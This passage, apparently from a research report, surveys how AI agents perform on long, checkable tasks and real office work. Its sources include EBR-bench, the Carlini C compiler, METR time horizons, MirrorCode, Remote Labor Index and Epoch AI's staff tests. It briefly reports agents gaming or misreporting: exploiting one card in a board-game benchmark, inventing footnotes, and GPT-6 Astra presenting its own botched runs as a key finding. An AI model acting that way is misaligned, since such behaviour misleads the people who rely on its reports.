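Another assumption is that errors are reversible. An agent can throw away a draft or restore an old copy of its code, but it can't take back a payment or an email to a client. If one in five of the errors it notices can't be undone, the success rate on the fifty-step task falls from 77% to 48%. Repeated attempts have the same problem, because the first attempt may change the conditions under which the second starts. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies one way around this, in which the agent proposes several actions and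 a second model picks one before any are carried out. This avoids repeating the whole task, but the second model has to choose without seeing what each action would lead to.

False alarms do the least damage. If the agent also wrongly rejects 10% of its good steps, its chance of success drops only from 77% to 75%, and it does about 11% more work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues more generally that when a system can generate new work, false rejections reduce its throughput but not its precision. They do matter when the agent has only one attempt. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent given one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Passing its repairs through a model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent could not try again.

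### Longer runs and larger teams

More recent experiments have given agents far more time, along with a reliable score. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), five models worked for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, professional work and games. An agent could test its work locally and submit it to a hidden grader, which returned a score or comments. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve, so the second six hours added only about three points.

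ByteDance Seed tested whether an agent's best score rises over time only because the agent gets more chances to get lucky. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1, so the agent was learning something from its earlier work. In one run, an agent trying to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions. Only 27 of them noticeably raised its best score, but that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The grader scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see which part was weakest and concentrate on that.

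On 18 tasks where different models started from similar scores, their gain over two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Models have clearly become better at using feedback, but these experiments can't show how they would do without it. Even the tasks in finance, law, health and education came with a grader's comments, meant to imitate rounds of review by a client, and an employer would have to pay someone to write such comments.

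Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied how best to use a large compute budget when a program can score every attempt. They ran up to 100 copies of an agent built on a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. Keeping the best result of 50 agents gave 81% to 100% of the gain from 100 agents. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N) when N is large. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore raises the expected best only from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Because this gain is proportional to σ, it is even smaller for an agent whose scores vary little.

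Longer sessions did little either. On a machine-learning task, the average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, and two separate six-hour attempts were a better use of the time. ByteDance Seed found what looks like the opposite, but with a stronger model and with restarts every two hours, when agents were still improving quickly. Restarting probably does more harm while an agent is still learning than once it is stuck.

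Letting agents share what they found did help. Wang and colleagues put agents in teams of ten with a common forum and kept the best team's result. With 100 agents in total, this scored 27% higher on average than keeping the best result from 100 agents working alone. On a task of translating a difficult proof into Lean, the best lone agent scored 19.0 and the best team scored 54.8. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, because a single team produces only one result to choose from. Appointing one agent as manager made the teams worse.

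All these gains depend on the scorer. Without one, another model often chooses between attempts, and its scores may barely differ. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 command-line tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed, and found that the median gap in a model judge's scores was only 0.049. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave agents a second attempt at failed tasks and concluded that the remaining room for improvement lay in choosing between attempts, not in producing better ones. Some larger reported gains need careful reading. In *MolmoWeb* (2026), four parallel runs raised a web-browsing agent's success rate by more than 20 points, but a model judge both picked the best run and decided whether it had succeeded.

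### A board game, played again and again

A reliable score is not always enough, as the research group Epoch AI found with a test called EBR-bench. Agents repeatedly play the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. They get the rules and can keep notes. Only the last few playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones for practice.

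Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far below an expert's score of 20. One problem was basic play. Each round costs the player some cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, and random play lost 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

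The agents also explored very little. The choice of deck matters enormously, and there are 32 broad types, but each agent used one type in at least half of its practice games. Some used nothing else, so their attempts were far from independent. Missing knowledge wasn't the whole problem, because a guide containing an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more. The agents had a clear measure of success and plenty of time, but they still didn't improve. This counts against the simple argument that a check and extra time are enough, because an agent also has to work out why it did badly and try something different.

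The results have changed since then. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, compares agents given ten playthroughs with agents given two. In July, the extra practice either made no difference or lowered the score. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models' average scores have been above the median of 13 human players, and the models have occasionally matched the best player, who completed all 21 objectives.

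Astra's first results were even higher. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that Astra had scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so the tactic was legitimate, but it bypassed much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

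Epoch AI attributes the learning gains largely to better notes, which are the main way agents keep specific lessons after the harness compresses their history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar behaviour in a different set of games, where Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. An outside audit of EBR-bench had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI decided not to make the agents tidy their notes, because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure. It also stopped running 18-playthrough tests in September, because the additional practice cost a lot and made little difference.

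## Long software projects with cheap tests

Agents have done their longest successful work on software that other software can test. In the board game, agents got a score but no sign of which choice had lost them points. A failed software test usually helps locate the part that needs fixing, so an agent can keep making progress for days.

A *test suite* is a set of inputs, each with the output that a correct program should give. An agent with a large program to write typically works like this:

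1. It receives a test suite, or writes one from the specification, and produces a first version of the program.
2. It runs the tests and lists the failures.
3. It picks a failure, finds the cause and changes the code.
4. It reruns the tests to see whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else. If the change did harm, the agent restores the old version.
5. When few failures remain, it adds tests for cases that the suite missed and returns to step 2.

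A bad decision does little harm here because the next run of the tests will probably expose it. The same error recovery raised the success rate on the fifty-step task from 8% to 77%.

### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one of the largest examples. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic set 16 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, and the computing cost just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

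No agent was in charge. Each started a session with no memory of the project, read the shared notes, and claimed a job by writing a file to a shared folder. It then fixed the problem and merged its changes with those of the other agents. After that, the harness started a new session.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. He gathered good test suites, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. The $20,000 does not cover his time or the work other people put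 into the compiler test suites.

Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC, a standard free compiler, does with none. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because its own version of that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but the fixes often broke something else. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

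### Measuring the length of a task

Kwa and colleagues' measure of task length, the time a skilled person would need, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives later results. For most tasks, METR pays people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

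P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew it would be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graded on the whole result instead of by an automatic score.

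By early 2026, the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR came to treat any estimate above 16 hours from that set of tasks as unreliable.

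The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

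### Greenblatt's estimate

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that horizons are far longer when work is cheap to test. He considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimated that the 50% horizon for these tasks on 1 March was between a month and several years, if agents could spend roughly what a person would have cost. He estimated that this was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought a ratio well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about 4.

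Greenblatt based these estimates on a few cases, including the C compiler and his own runs. He gave agents two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years, and he judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program rivalled a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. He did not name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates.

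The agents also needed some supervision. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he could reuse, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going, because they tended to stop before trying the harder improvements. The code was of low quality, though he later developed methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable. Quality is still a weak point for agents. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code against the standards for accepting it into a real project, and the best model scored 45.5%.

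Greenblatt also tried a research task that was easy to check but involved improving something already well optimised. The agents made only a few days' to just over a week's progress. Easy checking was not enough because progress depended on good ideas, and the agents were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

The long horizons also apply only to a 50% success rate. Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days even once the 50% horizon had reached years. METR's curve implies a smaller gap. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was five times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 and makes the 50% horizon about 13 times as long as the 90% one. A 50% horizon of two years, or about 4,000 working hours, would then mean a 90% horizon of about 300 hours.

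If Greenblatt is right, the length of one of these projects is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. Agents will finish some enormous projects and fail at some small ones, for reasons particular to each. METR saw a similar pattern when it gave a GPT-5 agent tasks of an hour and a half to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could tolerate this risk of failure better here than in most work, because the tests would show which projects had failed, at least in the respects the tests covered.

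### Who can run the check

Greenblatt says that when results are easy to check, developers can use the checks to train and improve a model, and an agent can use them at run time to correct its own work. He sorts tasks into three tiers by who can check them.

| Who can check the work | Use in training | Use at run time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Yes | Yes |
| Developers, but not the agent | Yes | Little or none |
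| Hard for anyone | Little | Little |

The law firm's reconciliation belongs in the middle row, because the benchmark's builders had the correct figures and the agent did not.

Greenblatt thinks performance differs much more between the top two rows than between the bottom two. He thinks this is because agents often make poor decisions and have trouble recognising them. If an agent can test the result, it can try again until the result is right. Without a test, the poor decision stays in the work, even if the model had plenty of training on similar tasks.

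Greenblatt has not measured these gaps directly, but two of his other estimates fit the claim. METR's tasks mostly belong in the middle row, because they have automatic scoring that the agent usually can't consult. He estimates that horizons on them were about 20 times shorter than on tasks that agents could check themselves. Horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, many of which are presumably harder to check, were only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tasks. The groups of tasks also differ in other ways. Greenblatt notes that the METR tasks that models still fail are not typical software work and are harder to complete through small improvements.

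He also expects progress to accelerate where agents can check their own work. An agent that noticed and repaired every mistake could finish a task of any length. As agents get closer to that point, each doubling of the task length they can handle should be easier than the one before.

### Rebuilding programs from the outside

MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests this kind of work more systematically. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original on any input, and check its own version against visible tests. The 25 programs range from Unix utilities to tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

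To succeed, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI keeps an average of 34% of the tests hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. It also scores the code in a separate workspace without the original program, in case the agent has just wrapped that program in new code. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

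Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251, and Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they count as failures. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

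Opus 4.7 had the highest score in June 2026, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Stronger models have come out since June, so 56% probably understates what agents can do now. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

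The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, although it may have raised some scores.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, set much the same task, and none of the nine models in its original evaluation fully rebuilt any program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that agents could run the original program but had no test suite, and had to finish within a thousand steps and six hours. One of MirrorCode's developers suspected that Meta had not got the models to perform as well as they could, or that some tasks were impossible with the information provided. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show how much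 the visible tests helped.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap to test would be years to decades. Nobody seems to have measured that horizon directly. Even a perfect score on MirrorCode would not confirm the forecast, because Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs in MirrorCode would take an engineer only months.

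*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest figures on 20 November, using an updated suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. As a rough comparison, Cotra's January forecast for task length at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

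If Greenblatt's ratio of 20 still held, the horizon on cheaply testable tasks would now be about 20 working weeks, or nearly five months. Even a two-year horizon would require a ratio of about 100. He argues that progress accelerates on these tasks, which implies that the ratio should have grown, so his forecast could still prove right. But the published results support a horizon of months better than one of years. This calculation is rough because METR has changed its tasks since he made his estimate.

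He also predicted that AI would advance faster in 2026 than in 2025, and this has held up better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess that estimate.

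Models' judgement still lags, as Greenblatt expected. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Easy to check, or easy to divide?

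A commenter who replied to Greenblatt's report on the Alignment Forum explained the long horizons differently. The commenter imagined an employer who could hire any number of people, each of whom could work on a project for only a few days before handing it over. Many projects that are easy to test would still get done. When rebuilding a program, for example, each person could pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing part, and use the other tests to avoid breaking anything, all without understanding the whole program.

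The commenter therefore proposed measuring a task by the shortest stint each person could work and still have such a relay finish it. By that measure, the horizon on these projects might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. The commenter also expected a human relay to make many mistakes wherever the tests didn't reach and to leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what the agents did. On this view, developers' ability to train models on checkable tasks only partly explains the agents' success, and it is the smaller part of the explanation for the longest projects. If so, agents should do worse on long tasks that are hard to hand over, even if developers can train models on them.

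Greenblatt broadly agreed, and accepted that the horizon might well be only a few days on that measure. But he pointed out that even such a short horizon could have large effects, because an agent that can do a week's work before handing over can contribute to very large projects. He also thought agents might become unusually good at working in relays, since they can already absorb a complicated written record much faster than people can.

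METR tries to keep long tasks that are just many short, separate ones out of its task suite. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could easily share the work. Building a compiler is harder to divide because its parts have to work together, but a good test suite breaks much of the remaining work into separate repairs.

The C compiler project shows how much it can matter whether tests separate one bug from another. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, but they got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini fixed this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to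 involve the files their compiler had handled. Further swaps narrowed it down, so different agents could work on different bugs.

Before that change, the agents could already check whether the kernel worked, so having a check was not enough. But comparing with GCC both divided the work and gave each agent a much more informative check, so the episode can't separate the effects of the two.

The Lean experiments are better evidence that the checks themselves matter, because the agents worked alone and failed nearly every proof once they could no longer run Lean. But those tasks were far smaller than a compiler, and the experiments don't show what an agent needs to keep working for months.

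A cleaner experiment would compare agents on pairs of programs that take people equally long to write and have equally thorough tests. One program in each pair would consist of many separate commands, like gotree. The other would have closely interdependent parts, like a database that handles many users at once. If agents succeed mainly because they can check their work, they should do about equally well on both. If they do much worse on the interdependent program, the ease of dividing the work explains a good part of their success.

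Researchers could also run the commenter's relay with real programmers, replacing each after a few days. If the relay finished the MirrorCode programs with only a modest increase in total working time, the long human times would be weak evidence of an agent's ability to keep a long project in mind. To test how much training matters, researchers could compare results across programming languages. MirrorCode's leaderboard generally has agents write each program in both Go, a mainstream language, and Ada, for which models have had much less code to learn from. The tests and the way the work divides are the same in both, so much worse results in Ada would suggest that training matters a good deal.

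None of these experiments would show how well agents do work that divides easily but has no tests. To find out, researchers could have agents review a thousand contracts without feedback, then ask lawyers to grade a sample. A team of agents could divide up the contracts as easily as failing tests, but an agent that misread a clause would have no failed test to show it the mistake.

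## How agents do on real jobs

Most office work is more like reviewing contracts than building a compiler, because an agent usually hands it in without learning whether it was right. Several groups have given agents such work and had people grade the results. GPT-5.2 roughly matched professionals on one test and failed 97.5% of the projects on another, so scores depend heavily on what work a test includes and what it counts as success.

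### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had already completed for pay. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, such as a 3D model, an architectural plan, a video or a web app. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

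Three people grade each project by comparing the agent's work with the freelancer's. Each judges whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well, to a standard a reasonable client would accept, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between graders, but graders agree often on any test where nearly everything fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time.

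In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 projects). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20 projects) and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 projects). The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck, and Fable 5's rate has a margin of error of about five points either way. All three models now have successors, which would probably score higher.

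The Center first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 had passed about 35 of them, and would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed every remaining project.

The agents in July also had better tools and larger budgets than the early ones, which had $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects a combination of better models, better harnesses and more money. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had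 the same setup apart from the budget, so the gap between them is better evidence of what a stronger model adds.

The Center published some of the work, including three of Fable 5's deliverables, and in its view none of the three would pass as finished work. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a client who looked only at that might well have accepted it, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

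### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, so the graders are the people who would have to use the results. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, trying to get agents to do them. He describes the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

First, Claude Code had to rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, using the paper behind the model and the original page. It quickly produced a page that ran, but some features were missing and many of the predictions were far from the original's.

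Second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about survey results that Ho had already written up. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The final draft had graphs and links, which the first lacked, but it still contained so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser, could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the article screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button to send the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

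Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing the web page and publishing tasks to his satisfaction by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of writing the article. He expected the chance of success to reach 50% in late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for writing.

In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that staff would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

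Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Including the task would have made the 65% figure a little higher.

By November newer models were available, and Hong (2026) tested six in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the index did not show this difference. However, the tasks were few and all came from one research group, so the 17-point gap may not hold in other workplaces.

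### Broader tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from a wide range of occupations, and an expert takes about seven hours on average to complete one. Epoch AI reported in February that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the test and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Models have improved a great deal since, so parity with experts is now a low estimate of their performance on it.

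GPT-5.2 also scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work probably explains more of the gap between this score and its GDPval result than task length, which can't explain much. Automatic checks also can't explain much, because people set the standard on both tests and the agent has no answer key on either. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce as text or code, and Ho describes benchmark tasks like these as "clean" and close-ended. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index end in a video or a 3D model, which the agent has to make with specialised software and then judge by eye or ear.

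In an MIT study reported by Fortune (2026), workers graded models' output on tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant the work was useful without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a "superior" 9 never exceeded 50%. Fortune takes this as a sign that AI will usually fail at jobs that involve many steps, creativity or precision. But many employees' work would presumably not earn a 9 either, and the scale measures how good the work is, not what made it difficult.

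This 65% and Epoch AI's measure different things. The MIT workers considered the AI's work good enough to use on about 65% of *tasks*. The leading models in Epoch AI's test met 65% of the *criteria* on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

A job also involves keeping track of several duties at once. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour days, in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. Small differences in reliability could produce this spread. If a day contained 20 duties and a single mistake failed the whole day, a model that handled each duty correctly 98% of the time would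 complete about 67% of its days, and one at 92% about 19%.

The choice of occupations matters too. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark should not represent the whole economy, because AI revenue will be concentrated where the most capable models earn the most. Their test covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When they released the test in early November, the best model scored 12%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra led by the end of the month, although they considered it bad at software engineering. The same model trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points at Epoch AI, so an employer can't rely on one leaderboard to choose a model.

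In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI examined research tasks that its own staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff decided what to delegate and probably kept back some work they expected an agent to get wrong, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks may well be lower than 46%.

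### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Meeting 65% of the criteria usually isn't like doing 65% of the job, because the criteria all apply to a single piece of work rather than to separate pieces that an employer could use one at a time. A financial report with correct arithmetic and clear writing but the wrong year's data meets most of its criteria, yet nobody can send it out.

Suppose that a task has ten criteria, all of them essential, and that an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each.

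| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent that understands a task tends to meet many of its criteria, so real criteria are not independent, and more tasks will be entirely right at any given average than the table implies. The gap between criteria met and tasks solved was still large on the accounting benchmark, where the best model met over half the criteria but no model solved even a quarter of the tasks in eight attempts at each.

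The criteria also vary in difficulty, and agents may be meeting mainly the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Tidy code and a clear write-up would not have made the experiment valid, because its main conclusion came from the agent's own mistake.

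A score of 65% can leave a person with more than 35% of the work, because they first have to find out which parts are wrong and may have to redo parts that depended on them. Ho probably put a good deal of effort into his forty comments on the survey article, and he still had to write it himself. A partial result can still save a lot of time when its faults are obvious and separate, such as a missing graph.

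Because the table is so steep, progress can also look slow for a long time and then speed up. An employer would still reject most of the work if agents improved from 65% to 82% on each criterion, but most of it would be acceptable if they improved from 82% to 95%. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, with people handing over one task after another as models reach the full standard. Epoch AI has begun to do this with charts. A pass mark can also hide improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI has graders compare different agents' work directly, and newer models consistently ranked higher even while almost everything failed.

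### Whether checkable work goes better

If agents are limited by how well their work can be checked, they should do best on work whose results are easy to check. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples.

An agent can't always check its work on a clearly defined task, though. A good definition also prevents misunderstandings, whether or not there is a test at the end. Models have also had a great deal of training in coding and data analysis. Epoch AI found that models with publicly available weights struggled even on these well-defined tasks.

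The early results on the Remote Labor Index fit less well with the theory that an agent's success depends on automatic tests. Scale AI reports that the successes were concentrated in audio work (sound effects and separating vocals from music), image generation (logos and advertisements), report writing and data retrieval. Some of this work can't be tested automatically, since no program can tell whether a logo is good. However, the evidence is limited because even the best agent passed only six projects.

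The agent's success with logos and sound effects is better explained by its tools than by how easily a client can check the results. The harness supplied tools for image, speech and video generation. Specialised models had already learned to produce such things, and the agent mainly had to ask for the right one. A client can judge a logo or a sound effect in seconds, which makes the result verifiable under a broad definition of checking, if the client's taste is the standard. But the agent doesn't have the client's judgement available while it works, so this doesn't explain how it got the logo right.

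The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly as the human hours a project took increased. This is evidence against a simpler version of the argument, which says that unnoticed errors should accumulate over a long task and make agents fail more often on longer projects. Its examples include quick jobs that agents could not do, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, and jobs that take people hours but agents minutes, such as digital art. An illustration that takes an artist a day may take an agent one call to an image generator, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. So the result shows that human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent has to take on this sort of work, but it doesn't show that errors are harmless when a task has many steps.

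The table compares several pieces of work from these tests and from Salapa's tax case.

| Work | How someone could check it | How agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an article to a newsletter | Compare it with the original | Copied the text, invented the footnotes |
| Rebuilding an economic model's web page | Compare its predictions with the original's | Unusable |
| Reconstructing five years of tax | Compare it with filed returns | Nearly perfect with a leading model |
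| Making a basic chart | Look at the chart and the data | Usually acceptable |
| Making a logo | Show it to the client | Some of the few early successes |
| Writing an article from survey data | Ask a careful editor | Readable, but not worth correcting |
| Designing an experiment | Ask an expert, or run it and see | Below the staff standard |

The models differ in age, so a failure in February isn't directly comparable to a success in the autumn. But Ho's three tasks all date from the same month, and his ranking of AI's performance on them is nearly the reverse of what the argument implies. He thought AI was okay at writing articles and very bad at publishing them, even though anyone can check a published article by comparing it with the draft.

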